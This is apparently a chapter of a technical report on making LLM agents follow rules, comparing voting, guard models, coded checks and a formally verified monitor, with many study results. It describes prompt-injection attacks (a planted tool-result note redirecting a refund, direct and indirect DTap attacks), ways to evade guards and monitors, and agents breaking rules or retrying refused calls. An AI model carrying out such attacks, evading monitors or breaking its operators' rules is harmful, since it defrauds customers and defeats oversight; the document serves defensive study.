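Voting cannot produce a correct answer when every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested failed the same 5.2 percent of problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The expected figure, based on correlations between pairs of models, was about 2 percent. The 5.2 percent figure is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that pairwise correlations can make a large panel look safer than it is.

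Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. For two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If each model accepts 20 percent of false claims and ρ is 0.36, 9.8 percent of false claims pass both models. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15 percent reduces it to 6.8 percent.

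Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured shared error in 15 open models of 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method of reading the verdicts, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. A team with a fixed budget should therefore probably look for more accurate models before more varied ones.

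### Less tidy tasks

Agents' tool calls are often harder to compare than steps in the Hanoi puzzle, where each step has one correct answer that the harness can compare exactly. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) recorded 1,140 runs of six models and found that repeated runs usually called the same tools in the same order but with different arguments. Two search queries can mean the same thing and still count as different votes. The refund workflow suits voting better because the model only picks an order and a complaint category from short lists.

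Voting on the final answers of whole runs improves accuracy only slightly. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents with four models on 200 questions that required finding and combining several facts. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points. Mehta attributes this to early wrong actions, which often send every run down the same wrong path. MAKER votes before each step takes effect, which should stop some of these errors earlier, but only if the model is more likely to choose the right action than any other.

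MAKER also needs someone to supply the plan. Meyerson and colleagues wrote the method for solving the puzzle into every prompt, and they distinguish between carrying out a plan, which they tested, and coming up with one. They also tried a version in which gpt-4.1-mini split up the task itself and voted on how to split it. With enough votes, it multiplied five-digit numbers without error and six-digit numbers with 95 percent accuracy. That is promising, but multiplication has a known method and a single right answer, unlike most office work.

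Bad plans are a common cause of failure. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The typical error occurred 18 percent of the way through the run. In 56 runs the error was in a plan or policy, so returning the agent to an earlier state would only have repeated it. Voting on the later steps would have made the agents carry out the wrong plan more reliably. In 72 percent of the failed runs, evidence of the error appeared before the run failed, but the agents seldom acted on it. If each call includes only one step, the model may never receive that evidence.

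For well-defined jobs, a programmer or a larger model could write the plan in advance. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found no consistent gain in accuracy from planning one step at a time on question-answering tasks with tools. Planning the whole task first, and replanning if necessary, used far fewer tokens. It also lets people check the plan before the agent acts. The paper notes that planning step by step may still be better for exploratory tasks, such as handling a customer e-mail that raises three problems at once.

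### What voting does for safety

Voting makes accidental mistakes rarer if the voting runs tend to make different mistakes, so it could prevent many wrong refunds. The harness must count the votes before it runs a write call, or three votes for a refund could trigger three refunds.

But voting makes the model's most likely action even more likely, even when that action breaks a rule. In the office scenarios described earlier, Gemma 4 31B broke handbook rules in 66 percent of runs. If it were that likely to choose the forbidden action in a single decision, voting with *k* = 3 would raise the probability to 88 percent.

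Attacks are a similar problem, because every vote comes from a model that has read the same malicious e-mail. Voting would almost eliminate an attack that worked on 2 percent of independent calls, but with *k* = 3 it would raise the success rate of an attack that worked on 60 percent to 77 percent. An attacker can keep rewording the e-mail until it works on more than half of the calls.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that splitting up the work has other safety benefits. A model that handles one small step needs little information and few powers, so it is easier to isolate and audit, and separate calls have less opportunity to cooperate on something harmful. These benefits are plausible, but the Hanoi experiment did not test them. The protection would come from limits on what each call can see and do, which a harness can impose without voting. Limiting what a model sees can also make harm harder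 to detect, since a model asked only to format a notice or fill in a name may not be able to tell that the whole job is a scam.

However, a harness can use votes as a constraint by refusing any write call on which the runs disagree. In Mehta's test, agents that answered only when three runs agreed were right 87 to 88 percent of the time with three of the four models, while a single run was right 74 to 82 percent of the time. They answered 54 to 62 percent of the questions. With the fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose only from 72.2 to 73.4 percent. A shop could pay a refund only when the runs agree and send disputed cases to its staff or a stronger model. It would still pay some wrong refunds, because on 5.5 to 10 percent of Mehta's questions the agents took nearly the same steps every time and usually reached a wrong answer.

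## Where to put a rule: in the prompt, in a guard model or in code

Voting does not help when a forbidden action is the model's most likely one, so something else has to enforce the shop's rules. The shop can write a rule into the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. It can add a guard model, a second language model that judges each proposed action before the harness runs it. It can also write the rule as code that checks each tool call. Code was the most reliable of the three in the tests below, but only for rules about facts the code could access and compare exactly.

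### One rule in three places

If the shop's rule that the customer must say yes before any refund is only in the prompt, nothing stops the model from calling `pay_refund` without asking. As in the office scenarios described earlier, agents break rules they have just read. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a customer demanded a refund after a service outage, and company rules required the agent to offer a service credit first. In each of three set-ups, the agent retrieved the rules in all 30 trials but made the required offer in only 14 to 20 of them. Small models may be worse at this. *LEANGUARD* (2026) used a model to judge *τ²-Bench* conversations and found rule-breaking calls in 14 to 15 percent of those with the two smallest agents and 5 to 8 percent of those with three larger ones.

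Code can't enforce the rule either if it sees only the tool call. The call contains an order, an item and a card, and it looks the same whether or not the customer agreed. Whatever the code decides, it will be wrong in one of the two cases. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, work out the size of this loss. If *p*(*H*, *A*) is the chance that call *A* follows the rules after conversation *H*, then ignoring the conversation adds at least

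$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}\big(p(H,A)\mid A\big)\right]$$

to the mean squared error of any prediction of whether the call is allowed. Suppose customers have agreed before 80 percent of refund calls. A perfect reader of the conversation makes no error. The best possible check without the conversation gives every call an 80 percent chance, for an error of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and no amount of clever programming can lower it.

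Kang and colleagues then ran 50 airline tasks from *τ²-Bench* four times each. The agent had to refuse in 24 of the tasks and change a booking in the other 26. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent passed in all four attempts. The guard was a second copy of the agent's model.

| Where the rules are | GPT-5.4, refuse | GPT-5.4, change | Claude Sonnet 4.6, refuse | Claude Sonnet 4.6, change |
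|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 75.0 | 19.2 | 95.8 | 50.0 |
| Prompt, plus code that can't see the conversation | 87.5 | 19.2 | 100 | 19.2 |
| Prompt, plus a guard that reads the conversation | 100 | 19.2 | 100 | 57.7 |

The code cost Claude more than half of the changes it would otherwise have made reliably. The guard did not, partly because it also tells the agent which step is missing, such as asking for confirmation. When the team hid the conversation from one version of the guard, the agent completed none of the 104 runs that required a change. (With so few tasks, the small differences in the table could be chance.)

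The shop could also have the harness show the customer the order, the amount and the card next to a button, and record the click. `pay_refund` would then run only if a matching record exists, so the code would not have to interpret what the customer meant. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested a similar rule in a drug-safety system whose agents needed approval before querying a government database. Without code to enforce the rule, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs. With it, no unapproved query went through, and all 15 runs still reached the right answer. The drawback of the button is that a customer who has already written "yes, go ahead" must click as well.

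### Seven conditions for unlocking a door

*Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared all three places on one task. In a simulated smart home, one agent controls the front-door lock and other agents send it requests. The lock agent may open the door only if seven conditions hold. A permission record must come from the right issuer, name the requesting agent, cover this door and match the current version of the home's state. A phone, camera or button must have detected the resident, the reading must be less than 30 seconds old, and the house must not be in vacation or lockdown mode.

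The team prepared 60 situations in which every condition held and 60 in which one did not. It presented each unauthorized situation twice, once with only a request to unlock the door and once with an added claim, such as that the homeowner had authorized it. The team tested four open models, two of them with reasoning both on and off.

With no rule, the models unlocked the door in 87 percent of the unauthorized cases. A one-line rule to confirm that the resident was home did not help (91 percent). Putting all seven conditions in the prompt, with an instruction to look up the home's state first, lowered the figure to 25 percent. A separate model that checked each request lowered it to 18 percent. These are averages across very different models, as the percentages below show.

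| Model | Prompt: wrongly unlocked | Prompt: wrongly refused | Checker: wrongly allowed | Checker: wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 31B | 26.7 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 31B, reasoning | 12.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 8.3 | 31.7 | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 27B, reasoning | 6.7 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 88.3 | 0.0 | 47.5 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0 | 71.7 | 40.8 | 1.7 |

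Llama's 10 percent does not show caution, because the model often stopped without acting. When the team turned on random sampling, its wrongful unlocks on requests with a claim rose from 15 to 61 percent.

The same seven conditions, written in code, admitted all 3,960 authorized requests and none of the 5,550 unauthorized ones. These totals overstate the evidence, because the code ignores the wording of a request and the requests covered only 120 distinct situations. A more informative test used program-generated violations of five policies covering locks, a garage door, a siren and a camera. The code blocked all 682 violations and admitted all 150 legitimate requests. Each decision took about a millisecond, compared with 0.4 to 5.4 seconds for a model with the policy in its prompt.

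The models rarely failed because they hadn't looked. In 177 of the 183 wrongful unlocks with the full policy in the prompt, the model had already retrieved the offending value. It often accepted a value because it resembled a valid one:

| How the value differed from a valid one | Accepted with the policy in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Capital letters (`Phone` for `phone`) | 69% |
| An extra space or character | 50% |
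| A partial match or wildcard (`unlock(*)` for `unlock(front_door)`) | 43% |
| A reading one or two seconds too old | 33% |
| A clearly different value | 14% |

Code treats `Phone` and `phone` as different strings and evaluates 31 < 30 as false. Some of the models' errors on such close values are minor, since a reading that is one second too old hardly endangers anyone. Others matter, because `guest_phone` may belong to someone who should not be able to open the door. When the values were clearly different, Mistral and Llama made nearly all the errors, while Gemma and Qwen made almost none as either agent or checker. The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as its role.

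Exact comparison would lock out the resident if a sensor recorded `Phone`. The code scored perfectly on the legitimate cases, but they all had clean values, so the test did not measure how often this would happen.

The models were much better at writing the check than at applying the policy. Given the rules in prose and a format for conditions, they produced a correct policy in 28 of 30 attempts, and in all 30 after one error message. Mistral, the worst at applying the policy, wrote all five policies correctly the first time. A shop could have a model write a check from its refund rules in the same way, and have a person review it before any customer's e-mail arrives. But none of these models is small, so the study doesn't show whether a model under 10 billion parameters could write the policies equally well.

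### Which rules code can take over

Translation into code is less reliable when a rule depends on the order of events. In *VIGIL* (2026), a monitor compiled from written instructions caught 69 of the 72 runs that broke those instructions and raised 8 false alarms in 80 legitimate runs. A model judging the same runs missed 24 violations. The monitor's false alarms came from translations that were too broad or got the timing wrong.

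Other rules depend on things that code can't easily read. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of 43 airline requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier lookups. Code can't record the conversation as easily as it can the lookups. *ActPlane* (2026) examined instruction files for coding agents in 64 software projects and found that 74 percent of the rules depended on context that nobody could define in advance.

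Correct code may also prevent few of a particular agent's errors. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), rules compiled from a policy document blocked no correct calls and removed every violation they could detect. But the small model Qwen3.5-9B made wrongful changes in 23 percent of its runs, and the rules would have intervened in only 3 percent. The code could not detect a wrong argument that broke no rule, or a misunderstanding of what the customer wanted.

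For the refund agent, code should check the amount, the card, the order's status and any deadline. A guard model suits questions of meaning, such as whether a reply counts as a yes or whether a message promises money the shop doesn't owe. Neither can check facts the system has no access to, such as whether the bottle really leaks. A later chapter discusses this problem.

The prompt should still contain the rules, because an agent given them is more likely to make an acceptable tool call in the first place. When Palumbo and colleagues kept the airline policy in the prompt and added code, the share of tasks passed in all four attempts rose from 58.0 to 67.3 percent, averaged across three frontier models. GPT-5.2 rose from 34 to 62 percent, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 76 to 68. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls relying on the prompt alone "Pretty Please" and advises against it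 wherever code could enforce the rule.

### What guard models miss and what they block

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured both missed violations and wrongly blocked requests on 1,070 office-style cases, half of which broke a rule. The rules covered, for example, amount limits, forbidden hours and access to other people's records. Every violation used a permitted tool in a forbidden way, such as a transfer above the limit, so an allowlist of tools would have caught none of them.

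Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the agent. The guards all judged the same tool calls, which it had proposed without seeing the policy.

| System | Violations let through | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, no policy | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, policy in prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Guard: GPT-6-Luna | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| Guard: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Guard: Clef-Flash (9B) | 13.5% | 12.2% |
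| Guard: PolicyGuard-4B | 32.5% | 2.8% |
| Guard: Qwen3-14B, untrained | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Guard: Qwen3-14B, trained on these kinds of policy | 8.2% | 7.5% |

PolicyGuard-4B is a small guard model trained on web tasks, unrelated to the system by Kang and colleagues. It raised few false alarms but missed a third of the violations.

To train the last guard, the team had one model write requests designed to produce either violations or legitimate calls. The harness ran the resulting calls in an isolated copy of the environment to check what they did, and the team then trained the guard on equal numbers of violations and legitimate calls. They repeated this for ten rounds, with the request writer drawing on tactics that had got past earlier versions of the guard. On new groups of scenarios that used the same rule templates, the trained guard missed 7.9 percent of violations and blocked 5.9 percent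 of legitimate calls. In a small test with a different simulated environment, it missed only 2.2 percent of violations but blocked 47.8 percent of legitimate calls.

Much of the training's effect was to turn warnings into blocks. The Qwen guards could either block a call or mark it for verification, and the main results count only blocks. If warnings also stopped the call, the untrained guard would have a miss rate of 3.2 percent and block 14.6 percent of legitimate requests, compared with 3.0 and 12.5 percent for the trained guard. A shop with staff to review the warnings might therefore gain little from training.

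With error rates like these, most of the requests a guard blocks will be legitimate if violations are rare. Suppose one refund request in 100 breaks a rule. Out of 10,000 requests, the trained guard would block about 92 of the 100 bad ones and about 740 of the 9,900 good ones, so nearly nine in ten blocked requests would be legitimate.

The test also used guard models for checks that code could have done, since the team confirmed every violation with code. Shang and colleagues accept that a shop with complete checks in code can use those checks directly. Their guard is for written policies that nobody has turned into code.

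### A small guard for a larger agent

A guard might manage with a weaker model than the agent needs, because judging one call is easier than handling a whole conversation. Kang and colleagues found some support for this. GPT-5.4-mini passed only 20 percent of the airline tasks in all four attempts when working as the agent. But it raised the full GPT-5.4's score from 46 to 52 percent when used as a guard, half the gain that a full-size guard produced. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5.4-mini, which may be well above 10 billion parameters.

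In *AgentPolicyForge*, a trained 14-billion-parameter guard missed fewer violations and blocked fewer legitimate requests than Claude Sonnet 5 with the policy in its prompt, but the guard is slightly too large to count as a small model. An 8-billion-parameter version with the same training did worse than Claude on both measures, missing 21.1 percent of violations and blocking 10.3 percent of legitimate requests.

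The 8-billion-parameter guard could still be useful as a second layer. If its errors were independent of those Claude makes when given the policy, only about 3 percent of violations would get past both, but about 18 percent of legitimate requests would fail. Shang and colleagues did not test this combination, and any shared errors would let more violations through.

Small guards do best on rules like those in their training. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained guards to apply whatever rules a user supplies. Based on their reported scores, the 4-billion-parameter guard missed 17 percent of violations on their own test and wrongly flagged 4 percent of legitimate cases, while GPT-5.2 missed 6 percent and wrongly flagged 42 percent. On a test with a different set of rules, the small guard missed 27 percent and wrongly flagged 29 percent, while GPT-5.2 missed 25 percent and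 wrongly flagged 9 percent.

Small guards also do worse than the best large ones on tests with attacks. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards on the same 1,220 agent steps, 352 of them unsafe. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 1.2 percent of the unsafe steps and blocked 7.2 percent of the safe ones. Qwen 3.5 4B missed 1.1 percent of the unsafe steps but blocked 37.1 percent of the safe ones. TS-Guard, a 7.6-billion-parameter model whose developers built the test, blocked about as many safe steps as Claude but missed 10.8 percent of the unsafe ones.

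The researchers then translated only the user's request, leaving the agent's actions unchanged. Every statistically significant rise in missed attacks occurred in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The worst case was Nemotron Nano 9B, which missed 46 percent of attacks in English and whose miss rate rose by 7.4 percentage points when the request was in Amharic. Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more safe steps instead, and the frontier guards hardly changed. A shop that uses a small guard should therefore test it in every language its customers write in, and should not let the guard approve an action that code has refused.

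## How a monitor decides on each tool call

Code that checks tool calls needs trustworthy facts to check them against, and a policy for cases where those facts are missing. *LEANGUARD* describes a monitor that handles both. Researchers at Case Western Reserve University and UT Austin wrote the monitor in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They tested it with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, in one of the few tests of a monitor on very small models.

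### From a proposed call to a decision

Suppose the refund agent's model outputs a call to `pay_refund` for order W2890441, the steel bottle and a credit card. LeanGuard would handle it like this:

1. The harness intercepts the call before it reaches the tool and treats its contents as unverified.
2. A piece of ordinary code, the adapter, reads the shop's database to find out who placed the order, whether it has arrived and which card paid for it.
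3. The monitor adds its own record of earlier events, such as which orders the agent has looked up and what the customer has confirmed.
4. The monitor evaluates the shop's rules on these facts and allows or refuses the call.
5. If it allows the call, it records that a refund is under way and only then runs the tool.

The monitor never treats the model's own statements, or text inside e-mails or tool results, as facts. In the team's example, an attacker plants a note in a tool result instructing the agent to put the price difference from an exchange on the attacker's gift card. The monitor refuses because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange. It would still refuse if the attacker wrote in the note that the customer had already agreed.

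The rules come in three kinds. A permit makes a class of action possible at all, and without one the monitor refuses. A requirement must also hold, for example that the order belongs to this customer. A prohibition blocks the action whatever else is true. If *c* stands for the proposed call together with the facts and the record of events, and *P*, *R* and *F* are the permits, requirements and prohibitions that apply to it, then

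$$\text{allow}(c)\iff\bigvee_{p\in P}p(c)\;\land\;\bigwedge_{r\in R}r(c)\;\land\;\bigwedge_{f\in F}\neg f(c)\;\land\;\text{ErrorFree}(c)$$

The monitor allows a tool call only if at least one permit covers it, every requirement is met, no prohibition applies, and none of these checks produces an error.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the shop forbids refunds to accounts under investigation for fraud, and the database fails to return the fraud field. A check that took the missing field to mean there was no investigation would allow the refund. LeanGuard fails closed, treating the missing field as an error and refusing the refund.

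Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) made the opposite choice in *Reason Less, Verify More*. They put four short checks in front of an airline agent's tools, and if a check crashes, the harness lets the call through so that faulty code doesn't block legitimate work. LeanGuard, which is more cautious, stopped 1,702 calls in customer-service tests, 72 of them because the software around it mishandled the precision of prices. That seems acceptable for a tool that pays out money.

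Rules can also depend on whether something held at the previous relevant event, happened at any earlier point, or has held continuously since some event. Each check can be limited to one order or one customer, so the shop can require the agent to have looked up an order before refunding that same order. A confirmation counts once, and only for the exact call the customer saw, so a "yes" to a refund of 54.04 dollars can't authorise one of 540.40 dollars. If the payment service times out, the record made in step 5 prevents a second attempt while it is unclear whether the money was sent.

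Models use such a record badly even when they can read it. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Qwen3-235B had to carry out the steps of a project on request, in a permitted order and without repeating finished ones. With its step-by-step reasoning off, it completed 38 percent of the projects without an error from the conversation alone, and 55 percent when the prompt also contained an accurate checklist. It reached 98 percent when the harness supplied what the record implied and blocked any step that contradicted the record. A trivial program that attempted every request scored 99 percent with the same kind of monitor, so on this narrow task at least, the agent's own judgement hardly mattered.

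### What the proof covers

LeanGuard defines the meaning of its rule language twice, once as the program that runs and once in temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events. Lean has checked a proof that the two definitions agree for every policy and every history, so every call the monitor allows satisfies the formula above. Lean checks the proof when someone builds the policy, so the check doesn't slow down individual calls.

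The proof rules out bugs such as a "since" rule that skips an event. The agent may still be able to cause a forbidden change, depending on things the proof does not cover, such as whether the recorded facts are correct. Records of customer consent were a weak point in the experiments. The proof does not cover how a conversation becomes a record that the customer agreed, and the team used a separate model to simulate a confirmation screen. Some of that model's records were wrong, including an approval that left out the customer's payment limit. A real button, as described in the previous chapter, would avoid this problem.

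Every call with consequences must also pass through the monitor. That is easy to arrange for a refund agent with a fixed set of tools, and much harder for an agent that can start programs. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, listed 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect. By their analysis, five of the routes escape every monitor placed above the kernel, the core of the operating system. One is a background program that keeps running after the tool call that started it has ended. A monitor in the kernel can see nearly everything, but not the contents of a request, so it could not tell a correct refund from a wrong one. (The team tested only four of the routes on running systems.)

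LeanGuard blocks general shell commands because it can't determine what they will do. *Tether* instead runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and keeps the changes only if the observed effects satisfy the policy.

Finally, the rules have to be correct. Of the four checks by Reddy and colleagues, the one on free baggage blocked 42 calls, including 40 that a correct solution makes. The one on cancellations blocked 161 calls, all correctly. Both checks are short, exact pieces of code, and a mistake in an exact rule recurs every time the rule applies.

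### Five models under the same rules

The LeanGuard team wrote 45 rules for the retail, airline and telecom parts of *τ²-Bench* and ran each model once on 278 tasks in three set-ups. The first had no monitor. In the second, when the monitor refused a call, it returned only a message that the call had not run. In the third, the message also included the broken rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

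Without the monitor, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With it, they executed none, which follows from the design because the harness ran only calls that the monitor had allowed. How much work the agents still got done is therefore more informative. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Conversations with a forbidden change, no monitor | Tasks completed, no monitor | Completed, bare refusals | Completed, refusals with reasons |
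|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 3.6 | 48.9 | 41.4 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2.9 | 68.3 | 66.9 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.1 | 83.8 | 79.5 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.4 | 84.9 | 80.9 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.1 | 77.7 | 75.9 | 71.2 |
| All | 2.0 | 72.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 |

The two smallest models made the most forbidden changes, so they had the most room to improve. When the monitor gave reasons for its refusals, average task success fell from 72.7 to 70.9 percent. That difference could be chance, but the data are also compatible with a loss of four or five points. Refusals without reasons lowered average success by 3.8 points, which is unlikely to be chance. The 27B model's drop with reasons is probably noise, because 35 of the 43 tasks it solved only with bare refusals involved no refusal in the run with reasons.

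The monitor makes the 0.8B model follow the coded rules as strictly as the 27B model does, but the small model still fails more than half its tasks. The 4B and 9B models are more promising because they completed more tasks with the monitor than the 27B model did without it. Each task was attempted only once, so this difference may be due to chance.

The team found 33 calls that made forbidden changes, in 2 percent of conversations, but this understates the need for a monitor because they found the calls by replaying recorded conversations, and a replay can't check consent. The monitor could check consent in the 2,780 live conversations where it ran, and it stopped 338 writes that the customer had not confirmed, counting repeated attempts.

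The coded policy also omits some rules. The judge model from the previous chapter flagged 9.7 percent of all conversations without the monitor and still flagged 6.5 percent with the monitor and reasons. Some of those flags were the judge's errors, and others concerned the omitted rules, such as not handing a customer to human staff too early.

All of the loss in task success came from retail, where the success rate fell from 73.9 to 66.0 percent. Airline and telecom each gained about 2.5 points. One likely reason is that LeanGuard's retail rules are stricter than the shop's own policy about changing an order more than once. Another is that the retail tools already reject many forbidden calls, as Reddy and colleagues point out, so a second check prevents few additional ones.

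The airline tools don't block forbidden changes, and such a change usually makes the task fail, so a monitor can raise task success there. The four checks by Reddy and colleagues raised task success from 29.6 to 42.0 percent for GPT-4o mini and from 61.2 to 71.6 percent for GPT-5.2, although they ran the GPT-5.2 experiment only once. The monitor in *POLAR* (2026), which refuses changes it can't find a way to undo, raised the average score of the small model Qwen3-8B from 0.35 to 0.46. Rules compiled for *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* raised Qwen3-235B from 39 to 54 percent but did not improve a 35-billion-parameter model that rarely broke them. The gain seems to depend on how often a model breaks rules that code can check, and model size alone doesn't predict that.

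### Attacks on an agent that may only read

LeanGuard also uses DTap, a collection of attacks on agents in simulated businesses. A direct attack comes in the request to the agent, and an indirect one is planted in data that the agent reads. The agents had permission to read the customer's own records and public data, but not to change anything. The table gives success rates in percent, without and with the monitor.

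| Model | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | Legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 46.7 → 3.3 | 3.1 → 1.7 | 20.2 → 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 53.1 → 3.4 | 11.6 → 2.5 | 31.9 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.6 → 7.5 | 27.4 → 5.4 | 59.8 → 11.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 74.4 → 11.0 | 37.0 → 4.9 | 67.4 → 12.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 40.3 → 3.7 | 28.3 → 4.5 | 74.9 → 18.1 |
| All | 57.9 → 5.9 | 22.3 → 3.8 | 53.1 → 12.5 |

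Among the four smaller models, attacks worked more often on the larger ones, probably because those were better at carrying out any instruction, including the attacker's. The monitor removed most of that difference.

The read-only permissions severely limit the agents' legitimate work, just as deleting `pay_refund` would stop the shop from paying legitimate refunds. In travel, finance and law, the agents completed no legitimate tasks. In the medical simulation, they could not register a patient, and success fell from 45.9 to 0.3 percent.

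Telecom was the exception because its legitimate tasks seldom require a change. Task success stayed at 75 percent, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent. A read-only monitor therefore barely reduces the usefulness of an agent that mostly answers questions. But the test can't measure how well the rules distinguish legitimate refunds from malicious ones, because the agents weren't allowed to issue any refunds.

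Even so, 289 attacks succeeded. In these cases the monitor allowed no changes to data, and in 158 of them it allowed no tool calls at all. The harm was in the agent's reply, which misstated a bill, asked the customer for passport or card details on a pretext, or gave a manipulated diagnosis. For customer-service and travel attacks that needed just a reply, the success rate fell only from 41.0 to 30.2 percent.

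### After a refusal

Agents often repeat a call that the monitor has refused. In the *τ²-Bench* runs, after 30 percent of refusals given without a reason, the agent's next attempt at the action was the identical call, which the monitor refused again. Giving reasons lowered this to 22 percent. The monitor refused 271 of the 2B model's calls, covering 141 different actions, when it gave no reasons, and 144 calls, covering 104 actions, when it did.

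Reasons also helped agents recover, which means meeting the missing condition and then completing the action. Agents recovered 5.5 percent of refused actions with bare refusals and 9.1 percent with reasons. These rates are low partly because many refused calls had no proper fix. Of 1,613 refusals under the policy, 344 concerned actions that the agent had already done or that the rules forbade outright. In another 534, the agent had called a tool that wasn't its own, mostly one on the customer's phone. The smallest model recovered five actions with reasons and five without, so a model may need a certain level of ability before an explanation helps.

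Some agents never recover from a refused tool call. In one task described by Reddy and colleagues, the same check repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. After a second objection, the harness in *Think Before You Act* (2026) instructs the agent to reply to the user instead of calling the tool again. For a small model, disabling the tool at that point may be safer, as Mingbird does with repeated calls.

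*KAIJU* (2026) argues against giving the model any reason for a refusal. A model that learns why a call was refused can rephrase it or probe the limits of the policy, and so can an attacker who controls the model. The risk depends on the rule. Knowing that refunds go only to the card on the order doesn't help a thief, so a shop can explain refusals based on rules like that one. But a thief who knows that the monitor checks commands for a certain word can avoid the word.

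Code can sometimes correct a refused call without the model. LeanGuard's repair program tries up to 32 edits, such as switching to another payment method on file, and returns the first one it can prove the policy allows. Wrong arguments caused 252 of the 1,613 refusals, and the program repaired 88 of those 252, typically in 2 milliseconds. In 64 cases, the repair sent a refund to the original payment method. The two smallest models produced 179 of the 252 errors, so they would probably benefit most.

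The team ran this search on recorded refusals, so no agent has yet received a repaired call. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later found the same correction itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. Agents that corrected themselves may have been more likely to succeed anyway. For refunds, it would be simpler to have code fill in the card from the start.

### Turning a handbook into rules

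Someone has to write these rules before the agent starts work. For LeanGuard, a language model drafted them from the benchmark's written policies, and people reviewed and corrected them. The rules for all three businesses total 583 lines of code.

That review matters because models make peculiar mistakes when they translate policies. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) counted the mistakes Gemma 4 26B made when translating the airline and retail policies. For each sentence, the model picks a condition from a list that people have prepared, such as "the booking is in basic economy", and names the tools that the rule should guard. It can't write arbitrary code. The model does this five times. Ordinary code then compares each proposed rule with the list of tools and looks for rules that can't work. Finally, the software keeps the rules on which most of the attempts agree.

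The retail policy's instruction to start by authenticating the customer became a rule that blocked every tool until that was done, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past the first step. An airline rule would have required the customer's approval before the agent looked up a flight's status. The checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed airline rules and 7 of 53 retail rules for defects like these. After the vote and the removal of duplicates, 10 airline and 5 retail rules remained. When the team switched off all the checks on a separate batch of translations, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. A frontier model's translation contained some of the same defects.

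A monitor can also correctly enforce a rule that misstates the policy. A telecom policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, and the model turned this into a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rules over recorded conversations in which the agent had succeeded. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The replay did not catch a subtler error in the rule against modifying basic-economy flights, which also blocks cabin upgrades that the airline allows.

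When Gemma 4 26B was also the agent, the rules cut the share of executed writes that broke the policy from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the shop. The team measured this with a separate set of handwritten rules. If the policy is read as letting a single "yes" confirm several announced changes, the starting figures drop to 36.8 and 13.6 percent, and the shop's final figure drops to 5.3 percent. About half of the shop's remaining violations were of two rules that the translation had left out.

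The share of airline tasks completed rose from 39.2 to 47.6 percent, and the share completed in all five attempts rose from 20 to 32 percent. Neither gain is statistically significant on its own, but the gains in the share completed in two, three and four attempts in a row are. Retail success hardly changed. On the airline tasks, Gemma's rules did about as well as 16 handwritten rules (42.8 percent) and a set that a frontier model wrote for $1.02 (46.4 percent).

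### One set of rules for several models

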